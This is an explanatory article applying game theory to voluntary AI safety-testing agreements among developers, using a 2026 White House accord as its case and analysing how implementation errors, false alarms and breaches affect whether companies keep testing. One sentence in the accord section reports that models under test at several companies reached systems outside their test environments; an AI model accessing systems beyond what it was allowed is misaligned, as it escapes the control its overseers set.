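# Stability of AI safety-testing agreements when developers make small errors

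## Safety-testing agreements and the ways they go wrong

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to put controls and audits around the most capable AI models. The accord is an example of a testing agreement, in which several developers (companies that train such models) commit to stated safety tests, controls or audits. Each party accepts a burden it could avoid, partly because it expects the others to do the same. But companies make mistakes. One may test late or badly, or it may test properly while its rivals believe it skipped the test. Whether the others then still have reason to comply is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

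According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, whose main business is chips. Others came to the White House and did not sign, among them the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

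The text fills one page, with a second page for the signatures, and sets out four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls, with which the company monitors the capabilities of its models, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The signatories singled out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and added that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
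2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they bring to light.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The remark about hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside the test environment.

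The accord's operative sentence begins "we believe each company should implement". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, both "believe" and "should" draw objections from a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Nothing a company later did or failed to do could prove such a sentence false. By law, a CFIUS agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and its drafters would write "will" or "shall". The accord uses "will" only where the companies undertake to meet regularly about standards and best practices.

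The objection is fair but slightly overstated. Near the end of the document, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory that hired no auditor would have trouble reconciling that with this commitment. It is much less clear what sort of auditor it would have to hire or what the auditor would have to examine. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the document contains no auditor qualifications, independence standard, testing method or duty to publish the results. It also has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance, and it leaves open what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

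Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei signed it but told journalists it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. The text mentions that turning the four layers into law over time may make sense.

The White House announced dates for the companies' commitments after members of the administration's AI task force met them on 3 December 2026 (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. (The White House listed SpaceX where the accord has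 xAI; Musk runs both.) The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, due by 31 December, and describes the whole set as firm deadlines. However, the board meeting is only an aim, and neither report mentions any consequence for a company that misses a date. The dates still matter because the original accord set none, so no signatory could be late before 3 December.

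A voluntary regime cannot bind a developer that would rather not be bound, as a commentary in Just Security points out about the voluntary government review of models before release that Trump set up by executive order in 2026. The same is true of the accord. No court or regulator enforces it, so a signatory will keep its promise only as long as it sees some advantage in doing so, and that advantage may depend on what the other five do.

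### Four events that look alike from outside

Suppose that in January 2027 one of the signatories launches a new model, and its rivals have seen no sign of an external audit. At least four things may have happened.

The company may have made an *implementation error*, an unintended failure to do what it agreed. It hired an auditor, who started on time, but the engineers gave the auditor access to an earlier version of the model than the one they later released, and nobody noticed until after the launch.

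Or there may have been a *false alarm*, a signal that the company broke the agreement when it had complied. In that case, the auditor examined the right model, finished in December and reported to the board committee in confidence. The rivals heard nothing and wrongly concluded that the company had skipped the audit. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit reports, so silence is poor evidence of a skipped audit, but it may be the only evidence the rivals have.

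A third possibility is a *dispute over what the text requires*. The company paid a consultancy to read its safety documents and interview its staff, and says this was an independent external evaluation. A rival says it was not, because the consultancy never tested the model. Neither is obviously wrong. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, and left standards for later meetings.

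Finally, it may have been a *breach*, meaning that the company deliberately broke the agreement. Its managers knew the audit would take six weeks, heard that a competitor was three weeks from launching, and cancelled the audit.

These cases may look identical to rivals for months, because in each one the company has launched a model and outsiders can see no audit of it. The rivals can't tell the cases apart because they don't know, as the company does, what work the auditor did and what the managers intended. The cases also do different harm. After an implementation error or a breach, a model is in use that no one has properly tested, and the danger to the public is the same whatever the managers intended. Their intentions matter for the next model, because a company that gave its auditor the wrong version will probably give the right one next time, whereas a company that cancelled an audit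 to win a race may well do it again. After a false alarm, the model has been tested, and the only harm comes from how the rivals react.

Better monitoring does not resolve a dispute over the text, because both sides can agree on every fact about what the consultancy did and still disagree about whether it was enough. They need a clearer text or someone with the authority to interpret the existing one, and the accord gives no one that authority. The commitments of 3 December could lead to the same kind of dispute, because the companies promised "minimum internal standards" for their controls, and each company can decide what the minimum is until they agree on a common one.

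### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A numerical example shows exactly how an error affects the others' reasons for complying. Three developers have agreed to run a full safety test on each new model before launching it. The numbers are invented and in arbitrary units. Each developer earns 3 from launching, and a full test costs it 3, counting staff, fees and delay. Each gains a further 4 only if all three test.

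This last assumption makes the example a *weakest-link agreement*, one that produces its benefit only if every party complies. The assumption is strong but not outlandish. The 4 could stand for public trust in the industry, which an accident at any of the three companies would destroy for all of them, or for freedom from heavier regulation, which the same accident would end. Some of the signatories made similar points in September. Huang, for example, said at the White House that safety is how a company earns trust, as Basu reported.

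A *payoff* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a party, counting everything the party cares about. If all three developers test, each has a payoff of 3 − 3 + 4 = 4. If a developer tests while another skips, it loses 3 by testing and doesn't gain the 4, so its payoff is 3 − 3 = 0. A developer that skips the test has a payoff of 3 from launching, whatever the others do.

| | Both others test | One other tests | Neither other tests |
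|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer skips | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the others do. In the left-hand column the best response is to test, because testing gives 4 and skipping gives 3. In the other two columns it is to skip, because skipping gives 3 and testing gives 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, in which each choice is a best response to the others, so no party can gain by changing its choice alone. The equilibrium is *strict* if any party that changed its choice alone would do worse.

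The example has two equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice, one where all three test and one where all three skip. Both are strict, because a developer that switches alone does worse. Its payoff falls from 4 to 3 if it skips while the others test, and from 3 to 0 if it tests while the others skip. No mixture of testers and skippers is an equilibrium. If two test and one skips, for instance, each tester would rather skip and the skipper would rather test.

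If the shared gain were 3 instead of 4, a developer would get 3 whether it tested with the others or skipped alone. "All test" would still be a Nash equilibrium, because no developer would gain by skipping, but it would no longer be strict, because no developer would lose by skipping either. A developer with the slightest doubt about the others would then have no reason to keep testing. With the original gain of 4, a developer that skips alone loses 1, so it would take more than a slight doubt to make it skip. A developer that leaves "all skip" alone loses 3, so the worse equilibrium is the harder one to leave.

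Every developer is worse off when all skip testing, getting 3 instead of the 4 it would get if all tested. No developer can bring about the better outcome by acting alone, because the first to test would drop to 0. A Nash equilibrium describes what each party has reason to do individually, so parties may be stuck in one that they all dislike.

### Two different games

Game theorists call this kind of situation a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Much of the public argument about AI is based on a different game, the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

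Changing one number turns the example into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer that skips testing while both others test reaches the market first, and this head start is worth 2 to it. Its payoff in that case rises from 3 to 5. Skipping is now the best response in every column of the table, because it yields 5 rather than 4 when both others test and 3 rather than 0 otherwise. "All test" is therefore no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is "all skip", which gives each developer 3, although all three would prefer the 4 they would each get if all tested.

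An accord without penalties, like the White House one, changes none of the payoffs, except perhaps by adding some embarrassment. It can only change what each developer expects the others to do. In a stag hunt that may be enough, because a developer that expects the others to test wants to test too. In a prisoner's dilemma played once it achieves nothing, because a developer that expects the others to test still wants to skip testing. Homeland Security News Wire's complaint that nothing in the accord alters the signatories' commercial incentives is therefore decisive if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but much less so if they are in a stag hunt. Even in a stag hunt, though, an agreement that depends only on expectations can collapse if an error damages them.

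*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that developers deciding whether to build superintelligent AI at all are not in a prisoner's dilemma, contrary to the usual assumption. The essay's model has two sides. If neither builds, both get 0. If someone builds, there is a probability *q* that the builder loses control of its AI, which is a disaster of size *D* for both sides. Otherwise the builder wins a prize *W* and the other side loses the same amount. A side that is sure its rival will hold back does better by building only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, or equivalently if *q* is less than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If the disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, this threshold is 10 per cent. Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does,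 but to build if the other builds, because holding back then would not avert the disaster and would hand over the prize. The essay points out that Amodei and Musk, both signatories of the accord, have publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

The dividing line depends heavily on how the prize, *W*, compares with the disaster, *D*. One reader of the essay replied that a decision-maker might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, in which case *W* could be nearly as large as *D*. If the two were equal, the dividing line would rise to 50 per cent.

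The essay concludes that in a stag hunt, strictly speaking, an agreement needs no enforcement once each side is sure of the other, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. This carries over to testing agreements, with the reservation that the payoffs for a single test may be different. In most cases, a developer that skips one test runs a risk of catastrophe far below 10 per cent, while a lead of a few weeks over a competitor may be worth a lot of money. So two companies could be in a stag hunt over whether to build superintelligence and in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to run next month's biosecurity test. The payoffs in the three-developer example were chosen to make it a stag hunt, and nobody has shown that the accord's signatories face similar ones.

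### More than one round

Developers face the same decision with each new model, having seen (or thought they saw) what the others did last time. Game theorists call this a *repeated game*, in which the same parties make the same kind of choice round after round and can base each choice on what happened before. How much the later rounds count depends on the *discount factor*, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives the next round relative to the current one. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 4 is worth 3.6 now if it comes in the next round and 3.24 if it comes in the round after that.

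Repeating the game can sustain an agreement even in the prisoner's dilemma version of the example. A developer that skips testing once while the others test gains 1, getting 5 instead of 4. If the others respond by never testing again, it loses 1 in every later round, getting 3 instead of 4. At a discount factor of 0.9, those losses total 9 (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...), so the developer does better by testing. At 0.5 they total 1, which equals the gain, and below 0.5 the developer skips. A company convinced that its next model will decide the race puts little weight on later rounds, so it may have a low discount factor even if its managers are patient.

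Developers can sustain a safety-testing agreement by being ready to stop testing when they think another developer has skipped its tests. But if their suspicion came from a false alarm, or from an auditor checking the wrong version of the model, they give up a working agreement over a mistake.

Errors therefore raise three questions about any testing agreement. The first is whether testing remains a developer's best choice when it knows that the others will sometimes accidentally fail to test. In the three-developer example, a developer that tests rather than skips gains 1 if both others test and loses 3 if either fails to, so the answer depends on how often developers fail. The second is whether the remaining developers keep testing after an error, stop for a while or stop for good, and whether they can resume testing once they have stopped. The third is how the possibility of error changes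 the incentive to comply. A developer that can pass off a skipped test as an accident has less to fear from skipping it, and one that expects forgiveness for real accidents has less reason to spend money on preventing them.

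## Whether an agreement survives small chances of error

In the three-developer example, "all test" is an equilibrium only if each developer is certain that the other two will test. No developer can be certain of that if the others sometimes give the auditor the wrong model.

Suppose instead that a developer that means to test fails to do so with probability *e*, and that one developer's failure makes another's no more or less likely. A developer that tests gets 4 if both of the others succeed, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)², and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is therefore 4(1 − *e*)². Skipping gives 3 whatever the others do, so testing stays best as long as

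4(1 − *e*)² ≥ 3.

Testing remains better than skipping for any error rate up to 13.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, testing is worth 3.61, which is clearly more than skipping. At 15 per cent it is worth only 2.89, and a developer that knows this will skip even though all three companies intend to comply.

Testing is worthwhile for a developer only if the chance that all the others test is at least three in four, because testing costs 3 and the shared gain is 4. Each additional party makes this condition harder to meet, so a weakest-link agreement gets more fragile as it grows, even if every new member is as careful as the old ones. With six developers, each relies on five others, and the condition becomes 4(1 − *e*)⁵ ≥ 3. The highest error rate the agreement can withstand then falls to 5.6 per cent, or about one failure in eighteen tests. The White House accord has six signatories, but its payoffs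 are unknown, so this figure is not an estimate of how many errors it could withstand.

A developer's own mistakes don't affect these limits if the mistake is accidentally skipping the test, because the developer then gets 3, the same as if it had skipped on purpose. A botched test, such as an audit of the wrong version of a model, is worse because the developer still pays full price and gets nothing. If all errors are of this kind, a developer that tries to test gets 4 only when all three developers' tests go well, so the condition becomes 4(1 − *e*)³ ≥ 3 and the limit drops to 9.1 per cent. For six developers, it is 4.7 per cent.

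### Trembling-hand perfection

The standard test of whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes comes from the German economist Reinhard Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He had earlier proposed a way to rule out equilibria that rest on foolish plans for situations that never arise, and found that it let some of them through. His remedy was to suppose that players make mistakes, so that every situation arises with some probability and every plan has to make sense. The name *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* comes from the picture of a player whose hand slips. For a game in which the players choose simultaneously, the test has four steps:

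1. Take the equilibrium in question, for example "all test".
2. Construct a *perturbed game*, in which every player makes each available choice with at least some small positive probability. A developer that intends to test will sometimes skip, and everyone knows it.
3. See whether each player's intended choice is still a best response now that the others make mistakes.
4. Let the probabilities of mistakes shrink towards zero. The equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if there is at least one sequence of shrinking mistakes along which the intended choices remain best responses.

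A strict equilibrium always survives small chances of error. By definition, a party that deviates alone from a strict equilibrium loses a definite amount. Expected payoffs change gradually with the probabilities, so a small enough chance of error can reduce that loss but can't remove it. In the three-developer example, a developer that skips loses 1 if there are no errors and 4(1 − *e*)² − 3 if the chance of error is *e*. When *e* is near zero, each percentage point of error reduces the loss by about 0.08, so most of the loss remains. The argument works for every pattern of sufficiently small errors, whereas Selten's test requires the equilibrium to hold under only one.

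Passing his test may mean very little in practice, however. An agreement that collapses when one safety test in a million goes wrong would still pass, because his test only covers what happens as the chance of error approaches zero. For a real agreement, the limit of 13.4 or 5.6 per cent is more informative than whether it passes.

"All skip" is also trembling-hand perfect, because it is also strict. If each developer means to skip but accidentally tests with probability *e*, a developer that tests deliberately has an expected payoff of 4*e*², which is less than the 3 it gets by skipping until *e* reaches 86.6 per cent. So trembling-hand perfection doesn't settle which of the two outcomes the developers should expect. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, give a two-player stag hunt with the same problem. Both players get 9 if they cooperate and 8 if they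 both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. Cooperating is best as long as the other player plays safe no more than 20 per cent of the time. They write that which equilibrium is likelier depends on whether people tend to play safe or to coordinate on the better outcome.

Hillas and Kohlberg also describe two ways to interpret the mistakes: players may actually make them, or may only be unsure what the others will do. The calculation is the same in both cases. A developer that has never seen a rival miss a test, but thinks each rival has a 15 per cent chance of missing the next one, has as much reason to skip its own as a developer whose rivals actually miss that often.

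The difference between the two interpretations matters when a player has to allow for its own later mistakes. Hillas and Kohlberg retell an example by Jean-François Mertens, in which two players agree on the right decision but have to vote on who will make it. If they choose the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically, and if each votes for himself, they toss a coin. A player who ignores his own chance of error votes for himself. But one of them must be at least as likely as the other to make a mistake when deciding, and that player does better to let the other decide. In every perfect equilibrium, at least one player therefore votes for the other with certainty. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its own testing team is error-prone has a selfish reason to hand the work to a more reliable auditor, even if nobody doubts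 the developer's intentions.

### When skipping pays exactly as well as testing

A single change to the payoffs makes "all test" fail Selten's test. A developer that skips while both others test now gains a head start worth 1, so it gets 4 instead of 3.

| | Both others test | One other tests | Neither other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer skips | 4 | 3 | 3 |

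"All test" is still a Nash equilibrium, because a developer gets 4 whether it tests or skips, as long as the others test. But testing is now *weakly dominated*, which means that another choice is never worse and sometimes better. If there is any chance that one of the others will fail, skipping has the higher expected payoff. The advantage is only 0.06 at an error rate of 1 per cent, but it stays positive however small the error rate becomes. No pattern of mistakes can make testing a best response, so the equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect.

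The agreement doesn't suddenly become fragile when the head start reaches 1. Its tolerance for error shrinks steadily as the head start grows:

| Value of the head start | Highest error rate, three developers | Highest error rate, six developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

An agreement with a head start of 0.9 is trembling-hand perfect and would probably not last long. A little embarrassment can also break the exact tie at a head start of 1 in favour of testing. If a developer that deliberately skips testing loses 0.1 to embarrassment, testing is again strictly best when the others comply, and three developers can tolerate an error rate of 1.7 per cent. An accord with no legal force could matter in this way, but only if the embarrassment is real and the rivals' errors are few. A head start above 1 turns the game into a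 prisoner's dilemma.

A Nash equilibrium between two players is trembling-hand perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated choice (Dán, 2025, *Computational Game Theory*, lecture on equilibrium concepts). With three or more players, avoiding dominated choices is necessary but not sufficient. An undominated choice may be best only if two of the other players tend to make mistakes together, whereas Selten's definition assumes that players make mistakes independently. A six-party agreement could therefore involve no weakly dominated choices and still not be trembling-hand perfect.

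### A claim that mutual restraint never passes

A commenter on an online forum applied the concept to AI developers and concluded that an outcome in which both sides hold back can never be trembling-hand perfect. If that were right, hardly any agreement to slow down could withstand even a tiny chance of error.

The comment's model has two equally capable developers, each of which either accelerates its AI work or doesn't. If neither accelerates, both get 0. If at least one does, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p*, and both get −1. If there is no catastrophe, the developer that builds the first safe AI gets *u*₁ and the other gets a smaller amount, *u*₂. When both accelerate, each is equally likely to be first.

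The comment correctly finds that "both accelerate" is always an equilibrium, because a developer whose rival is accelerating prefers to accelerate too, and that "neither accelerates" is an equilibrium when (1 − *p*)*u*₁ is less than *p*. It then wrongly concludes that, because holding back does not weakly dominate accelerating, this second equilibrium is never trembling-hand perfect. A choice can be part of a perfect equilibrium without dominating the alternatives, as long as none of them weakly dominates it.

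Holding back meets that requirement here. When (1 − *p*)*u*₁ is less than *p*, a developer that accelerates alone expects a negative payoff, compared with 0 if it holds back. The equilibrium is therefore strict, and strict equilibria always meet the requirement. The comment would be right only if the two quantities were equal, because accelerating would then weakly dominate holding back.

A numerical example makes the mistake easier to see. Let *u*₁ be 1, *u*₂ be 0 and *p* be 55 per cent. A developer that accelerates alone expects a payoff of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. One that holds back while its rival accelerates expects −0.55, and if both accelerate, each expects −0.325. If a rival that means to hold back accelerates in error with probability *e*, holding back is worth −0.55*e* and accelerating is worth −0.10 − 0.225*e*. Holding back therefore remains the better choice until *e* reaches about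 31 per cent, so a small chance of error does not make accelerating worthwhile.

In the comment's second version of the game, two developers that both accelerate run the risk of catastrophe twice. According to the comment, mutual restraint can then be trembling-hand perfect, but only if "both accelerate" is not an equilibrium. This condition is also unnecessary, because two strict equilibria can both be perfect. The comment's author warned that software did the algebra and that nobody had checked it carefully, but the algebra is correct and the error is in the definition of trembling-hand perfection.

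Some of the pessimism is still justified. With the numbers above, "both accelerate" remains an equilibrium until each developer holds back by mistake 69 per cent of the time, so it survives more than twice the error rate that mutual restraint does.

### Proper equilibrium

Trembling-hand perfection lets the analyst choose the pattern of mistakes, and some patterns are hard to believe. The economist Roger Myerson, in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), proposed a stricter requirement, *proper equilibrium*, in which players are far less likely to make a mistake that lowers their payoff a lot than one that lowers it a little. Every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, but the reverse is not true.

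The exact definitions of perfection and properness differ by one condition. In both, every choice has a positive probability, and ε is a small number that shrinks to zero. Perfection requires any choice that is worse than another to have a probability below ε. Properness requires the worse choice to have a probability of at most ε times that of the better one. Under properness, if ε is 1 per cent, the second-best choice can be at most a hundredth as likely as the best, and the third-best at most a hundredth as likely as the second-best.

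Myerson illustrated the difference with a game in which two players each have three actions. In a testing agreement, the actions could be a full test, a token test that satisfies the wording and finds nothing, and an open breach. Both developers always receive the same payoff, which depends on the pair of actions:

| | Rival runs a full test | Rival runs a token test | Rival openly breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
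| Full test | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Token test | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Open breach | −9 | −7 | −7 |

There are three pure-strategy Nash equilibria: both developers run full tests, both run token tests, or both openly breach. Any chance that the rival will test, however small, rules out the third, because a token test is at least as good as an open breach whatever the rival does, and much better if the rival tests at all.

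Both running token tests is more interesting, because it is exactly the sort of arrangement that might satisfy an accord with no common standard. Suppose that each developer intends to run a token test, but runs a full test by mistake with probability *a* and openly breaches by mistake with probability *b*. A developer that chooses a full test gains *a* from its rival's accidental full tests and loses 9*b* from its accidental breaches, for a total of *a* − 9*b*. A token test yields −7*b*. The token test is the better choice only if −7*b* is at least *a* − 9*b*, which simplifies to

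*b* ≥ *a*/2.

The token-test equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, but only because Selten's definition allows developers to accidentally commit an open breach at least half as often as they accidentally run a full test. The payoffs give no reason to expect this pattern. A developer whose rival runs a token test loses almost nothing by running a full test but about 7 by openly breaching, so Myerson's definition of a proper equilibrium requires accidental breaches to be far rarer than accidental full tests. Once accidental breaches are less than half as frequent as accidental full tests, a full test becomes the better choice, so only the equilibrium with two full tests is proper.

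If open breach, the third action, were impossible, a full test would weakly dominate a token test, and the token-test equilibrium would not even be trembling-hand perfect. Adding open breach makes the equilibrium perfect, even though neither developer would ever want to breach. Developers can therefore share a habit of token testing because they fear a breach that they all consider absurd. They lose this reason for token testing if they can persuade one another that a breach really is much less likely than an unexpectedly thorough test.

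Proper equilibrium assumes, without giving a reason, that players make a mistake less often the more it hurts them, which may not be true. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects to the missing reason and proposes a version in which the players have a more active role. A company does have some reason to guard more carefully against mistakes that could ruin it. But the assumption only considers harm to the player who makes the mistake, and in a testing agreement most of the harm may fall on others. Leaving a dangerous capability untested might do very little harm to the developer and a great deal to the public, so the developer's own interests would give it no special reason to make that mistake rare.

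### Errors that never stop

The calculations so far assume that developers know how often their rivals make errors and take this into account before deciding. They leave out how a developer responds after an error, when it sees that a rival has not tested. Two 1993 papers in *Econometrica* studied games in which errors keep happening and players respond to what they have seen. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite group in which successful choices spread while random changes, called mutations, continually disturb the pattern. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players are drawn at random from a large population, and each usually chooses the best reply to a sample of others' past choices but occasionally makes a mistake.

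In such models no outcome lasts forever, because enough errors in a row can upset any of them, but some are easier to upset than others. As errors become very rare, the group typically spends almost all its time in one equilibrium, which is called *stochastically stable*. In a simple game with two equilibria, this is the one that takes more errors to leave.

Suppose that in the three-developer example, one developer at a time is picked at random to review its testing policy. It chooses the best response to the other two developers' current policies, except for an occasional mistake. It keeps whichever policy it chose until its next review.

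A single error can end an agreement that starts from "all test". If one developer mistakenly stops testing, the outcome depends on who reviews its policy next. If the same developer does, it sees two rivals testing and resumes, so the agreement survives. If another developer reviews first, it sees a rival that doesn't test, realises that the shared gain of 4 is out of reach, and stops too. The third then has no reason to continue. With reviews in random order, the chance that another developer reviews first is two in three.

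Returning from "all skip" to "all test" takes two errors in close succession. If one developer starts testing by mistake, each of the others still sees a rival skipping and stays as it is, and the mistaken tester reverts at its next review. If a second developer also starts testing by mistake before then, the third sees two testers and may join them. Because a single error can destroy the agreement but cannot rebuild it, "all skip" is the stochastically stable outcome, even though "all test" is both strict and trembling-hand perfect.

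The model is small enough to solve exactly:

| Chance of error at each review | Average reviews from "all test" to "all skip" | Average reviews back to "all test" | Share of time in "all skip" | Share of time in "all test" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 156 | 15,400 | 96% | 1% |
| 5% | 36 | 680 | 82% | 4% |

Both error rates are well below the 13.4 per cent limit, but the "long run" may be very long. If each developer reviews its policy three times a year, they conduct nine reviews a year in total, so an agreement lasts about 17 years on average with a 1 per cent error rate and four years with a 5 per cent error rate. Anyone negotiating an AI agreement now will care more about those four years than about whether "all skip" prevails over the following centuries.

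A larger shared gain would not change the number of errors needed to leave "all test" or return to it. If the gain rises from 4 to 400, testing remains best in the earlier calculation until the others fail more than 91 per cent of the time. But a developer that sees a rival skipping tests still can't get any of the 400 by testing, so it stops too, and one error is still enough. With six developers, leaving "all test" takes one error and returning takes five, because of the weakest-link assumption.

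The size of the payoffs does matter in the simplest two-player games. Mailath and colleagues found that when a large population plays a symmetric game with two choices and two strict equilibria, it ends up in the equilibrium that tolerates the higher rate of mistakes by the other side. In the forum comment's game, where the chance of catastrophe is 55 per cent, that equilibrium is "both accelerate", which tolerates a mistake rate of up to 69 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for mutual restraint. With the same prizes and a chance of catastrophe above 60 per cent, it would be mutual restraint. The comment was wrong to say that restraint fails Selten's test, but it could correctly have said that restraint loses in the long run when the chance of catastrophe is between 50 and 60 per cent. A testing agreement among several companies is closer to the games in *Evolution and Long Run Equilibria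 in Coordination Games* (1997), which extends the approach of Mailath and colleagues to games that the whole group plays at once.

The main reason for the collapse of "all test" is that the developers in the model have short memories and don't think about errors. A developer sees that a rival's policy has changed and assumes that it will stay changed. If it understood that the rival had slipped and would almost certainly test next time, testing would still be its best response, by the calculation at the start of this section. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different assumptions:

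| Approach | Errors | What developers make of them | Question about the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trembling-hand perfection | Independent and vanishingly rare | Everyone knows how likely each one is | Is complying still best if others might slip? |
| Limit on the error rate | Independent, at a fixed rate | Everyone knows the rate | How often can others slip before complying stops being best? |
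| Proper equilibrium | Vanishingly rare, and rarer the more they cost | Everyone knows the ranking | Does the equilibrium depend on implausible mistakes? |
| Stochastic stability | Independent and rare, but they never stop | Each developer responds to recent conduct | Which outcome prevails after many errors? |

A longer memory would make developers much less likely to stop testing over an isolated mistake. In a variant closer to Young's, all three developers choose anew in each round, and each keeps testing if both rivals tested in at least 75 per cent of the last ten rounds. If a rival misses a test in one or two of those rounds, the figure falls to 90 or 80 per cent and testing continues. Misses in three rounds bring it down to 70 per cent, and the agreement breaks down. Once "all skip" is established, however, a longer memory makes recovery harder. A developer resumes testing only if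 both rivals test in at least eight rounds out of ten, which takes sixteen errors if neither has been testing. How long developers should withhold cooperation after an apparent violation is a question for the theory of repeated games.

Counting errors also assumes that they are about equally likely in both directions, which is doubtful for safety testing. Companies don't run six-week biosecurity evaluations by accident, so real slips would mostly be missed tests, making a return to "all test" even less likely than the table suggests. On the other hand, a company stuck in "all skip" might test deliberately, as an experiment, hoping that others will follow. Such experiments count as errors in the mathematics because they go against the company's immediate interest. If developers that ought to test fail to do so in 0.1 per cent of reviews, while developers with no immediate reason to test do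 so anyway in 10 per cent, the result reverses. All three then test about 90 per cent of the time, even though it still takes one error to leave "all test" and two to reach it.

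## When one developer certainly fails

In the three-developer example, testing is worth 3.61 on average to a developer whose rivals each fail 5 per cent of the time. The developer gets 4 if both rivals succeed, which happens about nine times in ten, and 0 otherwise. If the developer learns before its own test that a rival has already failed and won't try again before launching, testing is worth 0 and skipping is still worth 3, so it skips.

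Trembling-hand perfection can't reveal this weakness, because it makes failures so unlikely that the bad case hardly affects the result. An analyst has to assume a fixed number of failures, regardless of their probability, to find out whether an agreement survives them. Computer scientists have long taken this approach, designing networks that keep working as long as no more than a set number of machines break down.

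### Fault-tolerant equilibrium

In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) applies the idea to people, who, unlike machines, need a reason to follow instructions. He imagines players in separate rooms who receive an email recommending what each should do. Up to *k* of them may have missed the email, skimmed it or misunderstood it. The others don't know who these faulty players are, exactly how many there are or what they will do. The recommendations form a *k-fault-tolerant equilibrium* if every player who isn't faulty still does best by following them.

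More exactly, let *c* stand for complying, *d* for any other choice and *x* for whatever the faulty players do. When all the remaining players comply, a player's payoff must satisfy

*u*(*c*, *x*) ≥ *u*(*d*, *x*)

for every *d*, every *x* and every possible set of up to *k* faulty players. With *k* = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. If *k* includes everyone else, complying must be at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do.

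"All test" satisfies the condition for *k* = 0 but not for *k* = 1. "All skip" tolerates one fault, because one developer testing by mistake gives the others no reason to test, but it does not tolerate two. Kalai (2023) gives each equilibrium an index of how well it deters defection, and shows that the equilibrium is *k*-fault-tolerant exactly when *k* is below the index. The index is 1 for "all test" and 2 for "all skip".

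Eliaz suggests that players may tend towards fault-tolerant equilibria, because other equilibria require them to guess what everyone else expects of the faulty players. He concedes that critics may find this unconvincing. If he is right, that is bad for the three developers, because his argument favours "all skip".

Under his definition, a faulty player may have made a mistake, be malicious, or want something the others don't know about. Developers can therefore ask whether a testing agreement tolerates a missing audit without first deciding whether it was an implementation error or a breach.

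### Resilience and immunity

An agreement can go wrong because several parties gain by leaving it together, or because one party's failure hurts those that stay. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines a separate property for each danger. A set of strategies is *k-resilient* if no group of up to *k* parties can deviate together and benefit any of its members. It is *t-immune* if no deviation by up to *t* parties leaves the others worse off than if everyone had complied.

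Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, illustrates the difference with a bargaining game. If everyone stays at the bargaining table, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group of any size gains by leaving, so staying is resilient to every coalition. But a single departure cuts the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0, so staying isn't even 1-immune.

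The three-developer example has the same structure, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. No coalition can profit by skipping tests, but if one developer fails, each remaining tester's payoff falls to 0. Anyone who checked "all test" only for collusion would conclude that it was very secure.

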